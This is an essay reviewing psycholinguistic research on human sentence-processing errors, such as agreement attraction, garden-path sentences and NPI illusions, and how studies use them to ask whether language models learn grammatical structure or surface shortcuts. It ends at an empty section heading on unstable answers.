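# Human Sentence-Processing Errors as Evidence of Shortcut Heuristics in Language Models

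## Three kinds of human language error and how models are tested on them

Fluent speakers make systematic mistakes with certain kinds of sentence. They make a verb agree in number with a nearby noun instead of its subject, they misread sentences whose openings suggest the wrong structure, and under time pressure they accept words such as "ever" where English grammar forbids them. Psycholinguists have long used these mistakes as evidence of how people normally understand language. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also run the same sentences through language models, which are programs trained on large bodies of text to predict the next word. They want to know whether a model follows the structure of a sentence or relies on surface patterns that usually coincide with it.

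Arehalli and Linzen's *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* introduces the problem with a standard example, "The key to the cabinets are rusty". The verb should be "is", because its subject is "key". If a language model prefers "are", it may have learned to make verbs agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject. Or it may represent "key" as the subject, but the plural "cabinets" interferes with its choice of verb, much as it does in people who have full command of English agreement.

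A rule like "agree with the nearest noun" is a shortcut heuristic. It relies on surface features and gives the right answer on most training sentences, but it is not the rule of the language. The intended structure is the set of grammatical relations that a correct answer depends on, here the relation between "key" and its verb. Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, describes another shortcut, expecting a plural verb after several singular nouns, which works for "the cat and the dog" and many other phrases with "and".

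### Why overall accuracy cannot tell them apart

Suppose, for example, that the subject and the nearest noun are both singular or both plural in 950 of 1,000 ordinary sentences. A model that follows the nearest-noun rule gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores 95% overall. A model that always finds the subject but makes a random error in one sentence out of twenty also scores 95% overall, but it gets about 95% of the difficult 50 right.

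The two models look identical until the mix of sentences changes. On legal contracts, where the nearest noun might differ in number from the subject in 30% of sentences, the nearest-noun model's accuracy would drop to 70%, while the careless model's would stay at 95%. A difference like this between the sentences a model is trained on and those it is tested or used on is called a distribution shift.

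An informative test therefore has to focus on sentences where the shortcut and the intended structure give different answers. Psycholinguists have written such sentences for decades, in matched sets that vary one thing at a time, and have human data for them.

### Agreement attraction

Agreement attraction is the tendency to accept or produce a verb that agrees with a noun other than its subject. That other noun is called the attractor, like "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets". Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, elicited the error in the laboratory. Forty students listened to openings like this one, repeated each quickly and finished the sentence however they liked. They made 63 agreement errors, 50 of them after a singular subject with a plural noun nearby. The reverse arrangement, "The keys to the cabinet", led to only 7. Adding adjectives ("the ornate Victorian cabinets")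 had no effect on errors after singular subjects, with short and long openings each accounting for 25 of the 50.

Later experiments show the same imbalance. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) reports that speakers choose the wrong verb after an average of 13% of openings like "The key to the cabinets" and 3% of openings like "The keys to the cabinet".

Attraction also affects reading. In one of their experiments Wagers and colleagues showed people sentences one word at a time, with a key press for each new word, and recorded how long each word stayed on the screen. The times below are for the word after the verb, where the attractor had its clearest effect. (The original sentences were longer and had an adverb before the verb.)

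| Sentence | Grammatical? | Time on the word after the verb |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cell was rusty | Yes | 313 ms |
| The key to the cells was rusty | Yes | 321 ms |
| The key to the cell were rusty | No | 365 ms |
| The key to the cells were rusty | No | 333 ms |

A plural attractor cut reading time by 32 milliseconds when the verb was wrong but made no reliable difference when the verb was right. So an attractor can mask a real error without making a correct sentence look wrong. Some earlier experiments found that readers slowed down in grammatical sentences with a plural attractor. Wagers and colleagues suspect that the plural noun itself caused this, since it takes longer to read than a singular one and can slow reading of the words that follow.

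### Garden-path sentences

The opening of a garden-path sentence leads readers to an interpretation that a later word rules out. For example, "The horse raced past the barn fell" means that somebody raced the horse past the barn and the horse fell. The sentence is grammatical, but *Processing Sentences With Multiple Negations* (de-Dios-Flores, 2019) notes that most native speakers find it incomprehensible and judge it unacceptable even without a time limit.

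Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, built a matched set around the same ambiguity:

- The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet.
- The woman given the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet.
- The woman who was brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet.
- The woman who was given the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet.

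In all four sentences, somebody else supplied the sandwich and the woman tripped. Only the version with "brought" and without "who was" lets a reader assume that the woman did the bringing, and "tripped" then rules that reading out. The words "who was" prevent the mistake, and so does "given", which cannot be the main verb here. People have more difficulty at "tripped" in the misleading version, as they give up their first reading and look for another.

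Word meaning can weaken the effect. "The evidence examined by the lawyer" is less misleading than "The witness examined by the lawyer" because evidence cannot examine anything. Psycholinguists disagree about how early in reading this knowledge helps.

### The NPI illusion

A negative polarity item (NPI) is a word such as "ever" or "any" that needs a licensing context, typically a negation in the right structural position. It is not enough for the negation to come earlier in the sentence. In the sentences below, which Zhang and Gibson (2026), in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, use in a longer form, "no" must belong to the subject of the main clause, because "ever" is in the main clause:

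- No authors that the critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment. (grammatical)
- The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment. (ungrammatical, with a misplaced negation)
- The authors that the critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment. (ungrammatical, with no negation)

In the NPI illusion, people partly accept an NPI when the sentence has a negation in the wrong structural position. When they have to judge quickly, they rate the sentence with the misplaced "no" above the one with no negation but below the grammatical one. They also read "ever" faster when it follows the misplaced "no" than when there is no negation. With unlimited time, they normally reject both ungrammatical versions.

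The illusion is sensitive to wording. It does not occur when the relative clause contains "did not" instead of "no". *Lexical variation in NPI illusions* reports speeded judgements of two German NPIs, which suggest that only one type of NPI may be susceptible. Zhang and Gibson found that people with unlimited time still rated "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" higher than its ungrammatical control, but did not do so for the classic sentence with "the" and "no".

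A related error, the depth-charge illusion, is even more persistent. People take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" as advice to treat every head injury, but the sentence literally means that one may ignore any head injury, however trivial.

Attraction and the NPI illusion make ungrammatical sentences seem better than they are, while a garden path makes a grammatical sentence seem worse. A model that simply tolerated bad grammar might therefore resemble people on "The key to the cabinets are rusty" but not on "The horse raced past the barn fell".

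### How researchers test a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (which can be a whole word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Researchers can therefore give it "The key to the cabinets" and measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" without asking the model a question.

The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context:

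surprisal of word *i* = −log₂ P(word *i* | all the words before it)

With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is in bits, and each extra bit means the word was half as probable. A word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with probability 1/128 has 7. If a word consists of several tokens, researchers add their surprisals.

Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 1/4 after both "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets". It gives "are" a probability of 1/1,024 after the singular noun and 1/128 after the plural one. The plural attractor makes the wrong verb eight times as probable, so the surprisal of "are" falls from 10 bits to 7, an attraction effect of 3 bits. But even after "cabinets", the correct verb "is" remains 32 times as probable as "are".

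Whether this counts as an error depends on the scoring. Many tests use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single respect, and count how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The imaginary model passes both of its pairs, so its score doesn't show the attraction effect, but comparing surprisal across contexts does.

Tests of NPIs usually keep the word constant and change what comes before it, for instance by measuring the probability of "ever" after each of the three openings above. Paape points out that the probability of one word can change simply because the model's predictions have become more or less spread out over other words, so a change at "ever" does not by itself show that negative continuations in general have become more likely.

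Researchers can also question a model directly. After the sentence about the sandwich, a prompt might ask, "Who brought the sandwich, the woman or somebody else?" The answer is evidence of the model's final interpretation, which surprisal at "tripped" does not reveal. But answering also requires other abilities, such as following an instruction, and a wrong answer may reflect a failure in one of those. Many current chat models have also had further training to follow instructions. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) excludes such models to test what next-word prediction alone can account for.

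To compare these numbers with human reading times or spoken sentences, researchers need a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects a model quantity to a human measure. For reading, the common assumption is that reading time increases linearly with surprisal. If each bit added 4 milliseconds (another invented figure), the 3-bit effect above would predict a reading time 12 milliseconds shorter.

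For speech, Arehalli and Linzen rescale the probabilities of the singular and plural verb to add up to 1 and treat the results as the shares of speakers who would produce each form. With the invented figures, the predicted error rate rises from about 0.4% after "cabinet" to about 3% after "cabinets".

A mismatch between model and human data can come from the linking hypothesis as well as from the model. In the reading experiment about the key and the cells, the attractor's benefit appeared on the word after "were", whereas surprisal rises at the wrong verb itself. Comparing the two requires deciding how much delay to allow for, which depends on an assumption about human readers more than about the model.

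### Why the error profile matters more than the error rate

An error profile, the pattern of where errors rise and fall across matched sentence conditions, can distinguish explanations that a single error rate cannot. The table below compares the errors that Bock and Miller counted with the error rates that three simple procedures would produce. The 5% slip rate is invented.

| Opening | Agree with the nearest noun | Plural verb after any plural noun | Agree with the subject, with random slips | Errors by Bock and Miller's speakers |
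|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2 |
| The key to the cabinets | 100% | 100% | 5% | 50 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 100% | 0% | 5% | 7 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4 |

People make more errors in one mismatched condition than in the other. The nearest-noun rule would produce equally many in both, and random slips would be spread evenly across all the conditions in the table. The rule about plural nouns comes closest. On its own it errs far too often, but a system that usually made the verb agree with the subject and occasionally fell back on that rule would produce roughly the human pattern.

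Testing that possibility requires more conditions. One useful addition separates linear distance, the number of words between two items, from structural distance, the number of grammatical levels between them. In "The inscription on the door of the toilets", the last noun is nearest to the verb in words but furthest from "inscription" in structure. Wagers and colleagues cite an experiment in which the middle noun of such phrases caused more agreement errors than the last one. A rule that reacts to any plural noun predicts no difference between the two positions, and the nearest-noun rule predicts more errors from the last noun.

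Conditions where people don't make errors are just as useful. von der Malsburg and Padó test eight versions of each sentence, varying the number of the subject, the number of the attractor and whether the verb is correct. People reliably show attraction in only one of the eight, which has a singular subject, a plural attractor and a wrong verb. They think a satisfactory account has to reproduce the whole pattern, including the conditions without attraction. A model that showed attraction in every condition would match people on this well-known case but not on the others.

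Phillips, Wagers and Lau (2011), in *Grammatical Illusions and Selective Fallibility in Real-Time Language Comprehension*, report that people are accurate on some complicated grammatical constraints but unreliable on simple ones such as agreement. Most studies find that readers of "The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut himself" connect "himself" to the lumberjack with little or no interference from the hairdresser. If the wrong noun interfered equally with a model's handling of "himself" and of verb agreement, the model's agreement errors would resemble human ones, but its errors on "himself" would not.

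A lower error rate also does not guarantee a more human pattern of errors. Arehalli and Linzen found that a larger model made fewer agreement errors than their smaller networks, but its errors were no closer to the human pattern.

Researchers interpret error profiles like these in four ways. Some take human-like errors as signs of shortcuts, arguing that a model that followed the intended structure would not let "cabinets" affect the verb. Others hold that a model can track structure and still make human-like errors, since people do. A third group looks for shortcuts in the errors that models make and people do not. A fourth argues that error profiles alone cannot show whether a model uses shortcuts, because different internal procedures can fail on the same sentences.

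## Two readings of a human-like error: a shortcut, or structure with imperfect memory

Researchers who agree that a language model shows agreement attraction can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Some take it as a sign that the model uses a shortcut. Others think the model may fail to recover the subject reliably at the verb, which is roughly what many psycholinguists believe happens in people.

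### The case for a shortcut

In English, a verb agrees in number only with its subject. Changing "The key to the cabinet" to "The key to the cabinets" does not change the subject, so a system that applied the rule would give "are" the same low probability after both. If the plural noun makes "are" eight times as probable, as in the invented figures above, something besides the rule is affecting the prediction.

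Training adjusts a model to predict the next word of ordinary text. A crude rule about nouns works nearly all the time in such text, so a model may learn that rule. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a small network to guess, from the words before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. When they gave it only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, it still guessed right about 96% of the time.

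With every word available, the network made errors in only 0.83% of sentences, but in 6.5% of those where the subject was singular and the last noun before the verb was plural. Networks trained on plain next-word prediction did much worse. The small one that Linzen and colleagues trained did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger Google model, among the best of its day, chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network could not learn this kind of grammar from next-word prediction alone.

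That conclusion did not last. These networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) used the same test and found that LSTMs do learn the dependency if they have enough capacity. The argument for shortcuts now rests more on how a model came to make its errors than on how many it makes once trained.

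Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked subject-verb agreement errors over the course of training. They used PolyPythia, a set of openly available models with 14 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each size comes in ten versions, which differ in their random starting values and in the order of the training text, and the developers saved copies of every version at many points during training. For each copy, the researchers compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of a verb after openings such as "The athlete" and "The athletes near the bike". They counted an answer as correct if the grammatical form had the higher probability.

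Average accuracy across all the sentences hardly improved until somewhere between training steps 256 and 512, and then it climbed. The changes were much sharper within individual conditions. For "is" and "are", the models at first gave "is" the higher probability almost everywhere, whatever the subject. Between about steps 128 and 512, they started to match the verb to the noun just before it. The table shows which openings a model would get right if it strictly followed either shortcut.

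| Opening | Correct verb | Always choose "is" | Agree with the preceding noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete | is | Right | Right |
| The athletes | are | Wrong | Right |
| The athlete near the bike | is | Right | Right |
| The athlete near the bikes | is | Right | Wrong |
| The athletes near the bike | are | Wrong | Wrong |
| The athletes near the bikes | are | Wrong | Right |

A model that moved from one shortcut to the other would raise its average slightly, from three correct answers to four, but would start getting "The athlete near the bikes" wrong. The real models changed in the same direction. Their accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects, both alone and with plural attractors, and fell sharply for singular subjects with plural attractors. Accuracy then improved in all conditions.

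Word frequency explains the models' initial preference. "Is" occurs about 2.06 billion times in their training text, and "are" about 816 million times. For other verbs, the plural is more common ("know" occurs about 131 million times and "knows" about 11 million), and the models initially preferred the plural. Their accuracy on these verbs then collapsed for plural subjects with a singular attractor.

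Verbs whose singular form takes two tokens, such as "admires", went through the same stages, but later and with a smaller drop. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn to predict from one preceding token and then from two. When a model predicts the second token of "admires", the noun is two tokens back.

This is strong evidence that a shortcut can cause attraction, because the effect appears just as the models begin to follow the preceding noun. It is weaker evidence about a fully trained model. Midway through training, the models had low accuracy on both kinds of mismatch, as they would if they followed the nearest noun, whereas Bock and Miller's speakers made most of their errors after a singular subject with a plural attractor. The models' later improvement could come from learning the agreement rule or from using longer strings of preceding words, and Michaelov and Arnett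 leave both possibilities open.

They call the analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions about how models learn grammar until someone tests more specific predictions. They studied only English sentences with attractors in prepositional phrases, and the pattern varied somewhat between verbs and between versions of a model.

A larger study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), supports the idea that models move from word frequency to longer word sequences. It examined 1,418 saved copies of models with up to 12 billion parameters and three different designs. In all the models, predictions first tracked the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. Three simple quantities accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: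 a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context.

But the 98% figure has the same weakness as overall accuracy. The test sentences came from ordinary web text, where the subject and the nearest noun usually agree in number, so a model could follow the agreement rule perfectly and still match the simple quantities on nearly every word.

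The shortcut account extends to errors of meaning. "More people have been to Russia than I have" is a comparative illusion: it sounds acceptable until a reader tries to work out what it compares. The illusion is stronger in "More Brazilians made sandwiches than the Americans did" than in the version ending "than the American did", while "than Americans did" makes a normal comparison. Good-enough processing holds that readers often settle for a shallow analysis. Cong and Rayz (2025), in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, used such sentences to ask whether models do the same or repair the sentence into something sensible.

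Researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model from OpenAI, to rate sentences from 1 to 7, then compared its ratings with people's ratings from an earlier experiment.

| Sentence | GPT-4o-mini | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did | 5.55 | 6.5 |
| More Brazilians made sandwiches than the Americans did | 5.50 | 5.5 |
| More Brazilians made sandwiches than the American did | 5.10 | 4.5 |

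The order is the same, but the model barely separated the strong illusion from the grammatical sentence. When Cong and Rayz replaced nouns with invented words such as "vuns", all three ratings fell but kept their order. They take the drop as a sign that the model relies on word meanings as well as syntax.

Cong and Rayz also asked people and the model, "Who made fewer sandwiches?" They reasoned that anyone who had repaired the sentence would answer "Americans", while a shallow reader would repeat the phrase just before "did". After the strong illusion, people chose "The Americans" 91% of the time and the model 89%. But "The Americans" is also a natural answer for a careful reader who realizes that the sentence is about two groups of people, so the question does not clearly distinguish skimming from repair.

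The surprisal results were more mixed. Average surprisal over the whole sentence did not separate strong illusions from weak ones, or either from the grammatical comparison. At the word "did", surprisal was lower in the strong illusion than in the weak one or even the grammatical sentence, and Cong and Rayz infer that the models are easier to fool than people. But the sentences also differ in the word "the", which could make "did" more predictable for reasons unrelated to any illusion.

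The theoretical label is also open to dispute. Cong and Rayz expected the models to behave like rational readers but found no solid evidence that they did. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) attributes the varying strength of the same illusion in people to a weighing of probabilities.

### The case for imperfect memory

People make attraction errors even though they have a full command of English agreement, so an effect of the attractor cannot by itself show that a system lacks the rule. One step in applying the rule is finding the subject again when the verb arrives, and that step can fail.

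According to the theory of cue-based retrieval, memory can fail because readers find an earlier word by matching its features, so words that match only partly can interfere. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) sets out the steps that Wagers and colleagues proposed for agreement. On reading "key" in "the key to the cabinets", a person expects a singular verb. If "was" follows, no search is needed. If "were" follows, the mismatch sets off a search for a plural subject. "Key" matches because it is the subject, and "cabinets" matches because it is plural. The search usually returns "key" and the reader notices the error, but occasionally it returns "cabinets" and the reader misses it.

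Psycholinguists still argue over whether human memory works this way, but simple arithmetic shows that such a system would produce attraction. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a noun scores 2 points for being the subject and 1 point for having the same number as the verb. A standard formula called softmax turns the totals into shares that add up to 1:

share of a noun = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the nouns

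For "The key to the cabinets were rusty", "key" scores 2 and "cabinets" scores 1. The share of "cabinets" is e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 2.72 / 10.11 ≈ 0.27.

| Sentence | Score of "key" | Score of the attractor | Share of "key" | Share of the attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet were rusty | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The key to the cabinets were rusty | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The key to the cabinet was rusty | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
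| The key to the cabinets was rusty | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Being the subject always counts for more than matching the verb in number, so "key" has the largest share in every row. But making the attractor plural raises the attractor's share at "were" from 0.12 to 0.27. At "was", the subject's share is at least 0.88.

If the shares are the chances of retrieving each noun, the reader misses the error in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" 27% of the time. When "cabinets" is replaced with "cabinet", the reader always notices the error, because both nouns are singular and clash with "were". In the grammatical sentences, which use "was", the reader perceives a false error only when retrieving "cabinets", which happens 5% of the time. The attractor therefore often hides a real error but rarely causes a false alarm, as in the reading times Wagers and colleagues recorded.

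Many language models contain a similar mechanism. Transformers, the design behind GPT models and most other current language models, use a calculation called attention to bring in information from earlier in the text. Each attention head, one of many small units working in parallel, computes a list of numbers from the current token (the query) and compares it with a list computed from each earlier token (a key). Closer matches get higher scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head passes on a weighted blend of information from the earlier tokens.

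Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, proposed this calculation as a model of cue-based retrieval. The query corresponds to the cues at the verb, and the keys to the features of words in memory. In older retrieval models, researchers had to choose features such as "subject" and "plural" by hand, whereas a transformer learns its own by predicting the next word.

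They tested the idea on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, using sentences from human experiments on verbs and on reflexive pronouns such as "himself". In ungrammatical sentences with a singular subject, a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the plural verb. They found no such effect with plural subjects, so the model reproduced the human imbalance.

Ryu and Lewis then identified the few attention heads that usually linked a verb to its subject. They used entropy to measure how widely these heads spread their attention at the verb. Entropy is high when many words receive similar weights and low when one word dominates. Attention was more spread out when the attractor matched the verb, as a theory of competing nouns predicts.

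Reflexives gave less support. The wrong noun lowered the surprisal of a mismatched pronoun, but the heads that are supposed to explain this effect, those that track reflexives, showed no corresponding change in attention. According to Phillips and colleagues, most human studies find little or no interference with reflexives.

The link between attention and reading holds outside specially written sentences. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, found that the spread of GPT-2's attention helped predict how long people spent on words in natural text, even after they accounted for surprisal.

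But a model with 144 attention heads performs 144 retrievals at every word, while people can perform only one or two according to theories of human memory. There is also no obvious way to combine so many heads into a single measure of difficulty. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, therefore built a model with a single attention head. The rest of the model was a simple network that carries information poorly over long distances, so it had to rely on attention to find earlier words.

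They trained fifteen versions on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. All fifteen learned to predict the next word, and ten also learned to label each word with its grammatical role, to encourage attention to syntax. On about 17,000 ordinary sentences, the models gave the subject the largest weight at the verb far more often than chance, and the grammatical training made this more frequent.

The main test used materials from a human experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg. Participants memorised a verb, saw the opening of a sentence and judged whether the verb could continue it. Some attractors matched the verb in number ("The drawer with the handles" before "open"), some matched in meaning ("The drawer with the knife" before "cuts"), and some matched in both ("The drawer with the knives" before "cut"). People accepted bad continuations more often when the attractor matched in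 either respect, and the two effects were additive.

To compare this with attention, Timkey and Linzen took the subject's share of the weight on the two nouns:

relative attention = attention to the subject / (attention to the subject + attention to the other noun)

A reader should notice the problem more often when this value is higher. Matching attractors lowered both relative attention and surprisal, and the effects of grammatical number and meaning were additive, as they were in people. The pattern was the same with and without the extra grammatical training. In GPT-2, by contrast, one head showed interference only from number and another only from meaning, so the conclusion would have depended on the researcher's choice of head.

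The single-head model was much worse at predicting how often people notice a problem. With no matching attractor, people correctly rejected the continuation 75% to 90% of the time, but the subject's relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56. In the illustration above, that would make the subject cue worth about 0.1 to 0.2 points instead of 2. Timkey and Linzen found that the model often spread its attention over many earlier words, because nothing in its training required it to settle on one. They also say it is unclear whether the model learned anything like a "subject" feature. So the direction of the effects supports the memory account, but the attention weights are little evidence that structure dominates.

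Emura and Sugawara (2026) provide a different kind of support in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, where the same model does two tasks at once. They mixed sums into sentences, word by word, and asked questions about plausible sentences ("The bartender blended the cocktail") and implausible ones ("The cocktail blended the bartender"). In one condition the model also had to solve the sums, and in another it could ignore them. They kept only constructions that a model understood at least 80% of the time without any sums.

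OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini lost more accuracy on implausible sentences than on plausible ones when they had to solve the sums. They could evidently use the structure of these sentences, but did so less reliably under load. But four other models did about as badly when they could ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, which looks more like distraction than limited memory. Emura and Sugawara describe the shift as rational inference but acknowledge that researchers have also used good-enough processing to explain it in people. Cong and Rayz's good-enough label for similar chat-model behaviour is therefore one of several that would fit.

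### What each side has to concede

Attraction errors alone don't prove that a model uses a shortcut. They show that the number of the wrong noun affects the prediction, which can also happen in a system that uses the subject. A strict nearest-noun rule would fail on every sentence where the nearest noun and the subject differ in number, but the network that Linzen and colleagues trained to predict verb number got more than 93% of these sentences right.

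In one case, the surface form of a word misleads people but does not clearly mislead a model. The Russian word "večerinki" can mean "of a party" or, as a subject, "parties". The genitive plural, "večerinok", does not have this ambiguity. After openings like "The room for parties", Russian speakers make more agreement errors when the second noun, the attractor, is singular but looks like a plural subject than when it is plural. Turk and Neu tested a Russian GPT-2 model, which showed ordinary attraction elsewhere but did not clearly reproduce this reversal. They suggest that the model may rely more than people do on the surrounding syntax.

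Proponents of the memory account have to explain why a language model should have trouble with memory. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, but a transformer has direct access to every earlier token in a short sentence. If "cabinets" interferes, the likely reason is that the model learned in training to give number some weight as a cue, because matching number picks out the right noun in most sentences. Relying on a cue because it usually works is close to the definition of a shortcut heuristic.

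If the subject cue in the illustration is worth 0 points instead of 2, the share of "cabinets" at "were" is 0.73, compared with 0.50 for "cabinet". Attraction therefore appears whether structure counts for a great deal or for nothing. The two accounts differ in how much weight the subject carries, and we can't infer that weight from the existence of attraction.

Attention is also a less reliable guide to retrieval than the analogy suggests. Turk and Neu measured both surprisal and the spread of attention in English, German, Russian and Turkish. Plural attractors lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb in all four languages, though the Turkish evidence was weak. Attention became more spread out in English and German, but the direction of the effect was unclear in Russian and Turkish.

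Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, question whether ordinary transformers search the right kind of memory. They compared a standard transformer with one that builds phrases as it goes and treats each finished phrase as a single unit. The spread of attention in both models helped predict the reading times of 180 people, but the phrase-based model improved the predictions by almost three times as much (96 against 35 on a statistical measure of fit). Each model also captured something the other missed. The comparison somewhat favours the phrase-based model, because the researchers gave it the correct structure of each sentence in advance. Still, a good match between people and attention over single words would leave out much of what the memory account claims about structure.

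Testing sentences with more nouns can narrow the possibilities, and so can directly studying the components that carry out agreement. A system that usually finds the subject but sometimes falls back on the nearest noun should make errors equally often after one plural noun and after three. In the retrieval illustration, the weights of the plural nouns add up, so three of them together take 0.52 of the weight at "were", even though each scores less than the subject. Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict verb number, and its errors rose from 4.1% after one attractor to 17.6% after four, more like the retrieval system. But a shortcut that counted plural nouns could produce the same rise.

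## Two readings of an error people do not make: a shortcut, or a different system and test

The network that Linzen and colleagues trained made more errors with each extra attractor, but people apparently don't. Some researchers consider mismatches like this better evidence of a shortcut than attraction itself, because fluent speakers also make attraction errors.

### Errors that follow word order

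Human agreement errors depend on sentence structure. In phrases like "The helicopter for the flights over the canyon", people make more errors when the middle noun is plural than when the last noun is. They also make slightly fewer errors when the attractor is inside a relative clause ("The demo tape that promoted the rock singers") than when it is in a prepositional phrase ("The demo tape from the popular rock singers"). A common explanation is that nouns inside a clause interfere less with a subject outside it.

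There is no reason to expect a system that ignores structure to fail in this pattern. So if a model makes more errors when fewer words separate the wrong noun from the verb, or makes errors where people have little trouble, it probably determines the verb's number in some other way.

Linzen and Leonard (2018) made an early comparison of this kind in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. They trained LSTMs on about 1.27 million sentence openings from Wikipedia to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They asked 384 people to choose between "is" and "are" after openings like the two about the demo tape, and tested the networks on the same materials.

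Both people and networks made more errors when the two nouns differed in number, especially when the subject was singular. But the networks made far more errors after relative clauses than after prepositional phrases, the opposite of the human tendency. In their worst condition, the small networks were wrong 30% of the time and the large ones 24%.

Those rates are not especially high by human standards. People chose the wrong verb 22.6% of the time when a singular subject was followed by a relative clause containing a plural noun. After prepositional phrases, the networks made fewer errors than people, and when the nouns matched in number, the networks made none, while people still made errors about 7% of the time. The networks had trouble with one construction, which an overall error rate would have hidden.

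A second experiment, with 144 new participants, used openings such as "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". People's errors depended on whether "worms" was singular or plural, and making "trees" plural too had no reliable effect. The networks made more errors when both nouns were plural. But "trees" almost never affected them when it was the only plural noun, even though it was the last word before the verb, so they were not following a nearest-noun rule.

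Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks used a different shortcut, expecting relative clauses to be short. Such a network would treat the clause about the worms as finished after a few words and then ignore its nouns. Interference should then be stronger when the main verb comes soon after "that". They tested this by reversing the phrases, as in "The bird near the trees that eats the worms", and the networks' error rate more than doubled.

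They also tried "The lion that the tigers" and "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers". The next verb belongs to the tigers and should be plural. The nearest noun was always "tigers", but as the clause got longer, the networks increasingly predicted a singular verb, as if the clause were over and the verb belonged to the lion.

This is strong evidence of a shortcut because the researchers identified a specific rule and then confirmed its predictions on new sentences. But the rule still depends on some grammar. To apply it, a network has to detect that a relative clause has begun, even though it misidentifies where the clause ends.

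These networks learned only to predict the number of a verb, so they were not language models in the usual sense. Arehalli and Linzen trained LSTMs to predict the next word, and these LSTMs had more trouble with prepositional phrases than with relative clauses, as people do. But a noun next to the verb still affected them more than a noun structurally closer to the subject.

Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023), in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, found the same sensitivity to word order in 32 versions of T5, a transformer that turns one piece of text into another. Nineteen ranged from 16 million to 364 million parameters. The other thirteen each had 63 million parameters and differed in their training text, which ranged from 1 million to 1 billion words.

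The task was to change a past-tense sentence into the present. English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" look the same with singular and plural subjects, so to change "liked" into "likes" or "like", a model has to work out whether the verb should be singular or plural. The researchers gave the models extra training on 1,098 examples in which no other noun came between the subject and the verb. Agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the nearest noun gave the same answer in these examples, so the training did not favor either rule.

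The test sentences had up to two nouns between the subject and the verb, in prepositional phrases, relative clauses or both. The table compares the models' results with human results from earlier experiments. A "wrong-number noun" is one that differs in number from the subject.

| Comparison | People | The 32 models |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong-number noun, next to the subject or next to the verb | More errors when it is next to the subject | All made more errors when it was next to the verb (a reliable difference in 30) |
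| Two wrong-number nouns, or only the one next to the subject | No more errors with two | All made more errors with two (reliable in all 32) |
| Two wrong-number nouns, or only the one next to the verb | No added effect of a second noun | 30 made more errors with two (reliable in 20) |

Larger models made fewer errors in most conditions, but their pattern of errors did not become more like that of humans. Most of the 32 models did share one human pattern, making more errors after a singular subject with a plural attractor than after a plural subject with a singular attractor.

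The test sentences were ambiguous. In "The student near the dean by the professors", the professors could be standing by the dean or by the student. If they are by the student, "professors" is structurally as close to the subject as "dean", and the sentence no longer contrasts structural with linear distance. The original human experiment avoided this by using phrases that made sense only one way, such as flights over a canyon. Wilson and colleagues report that the models behaved essentially the same way on the original sentences, but they had not yet run statistical tests on those results. They also did not give people the tense-changing task. The consistency across 32 models is good evidence that word order affected the models more than it affects people, though even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

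### Unstable answers and a bias towards "yes"

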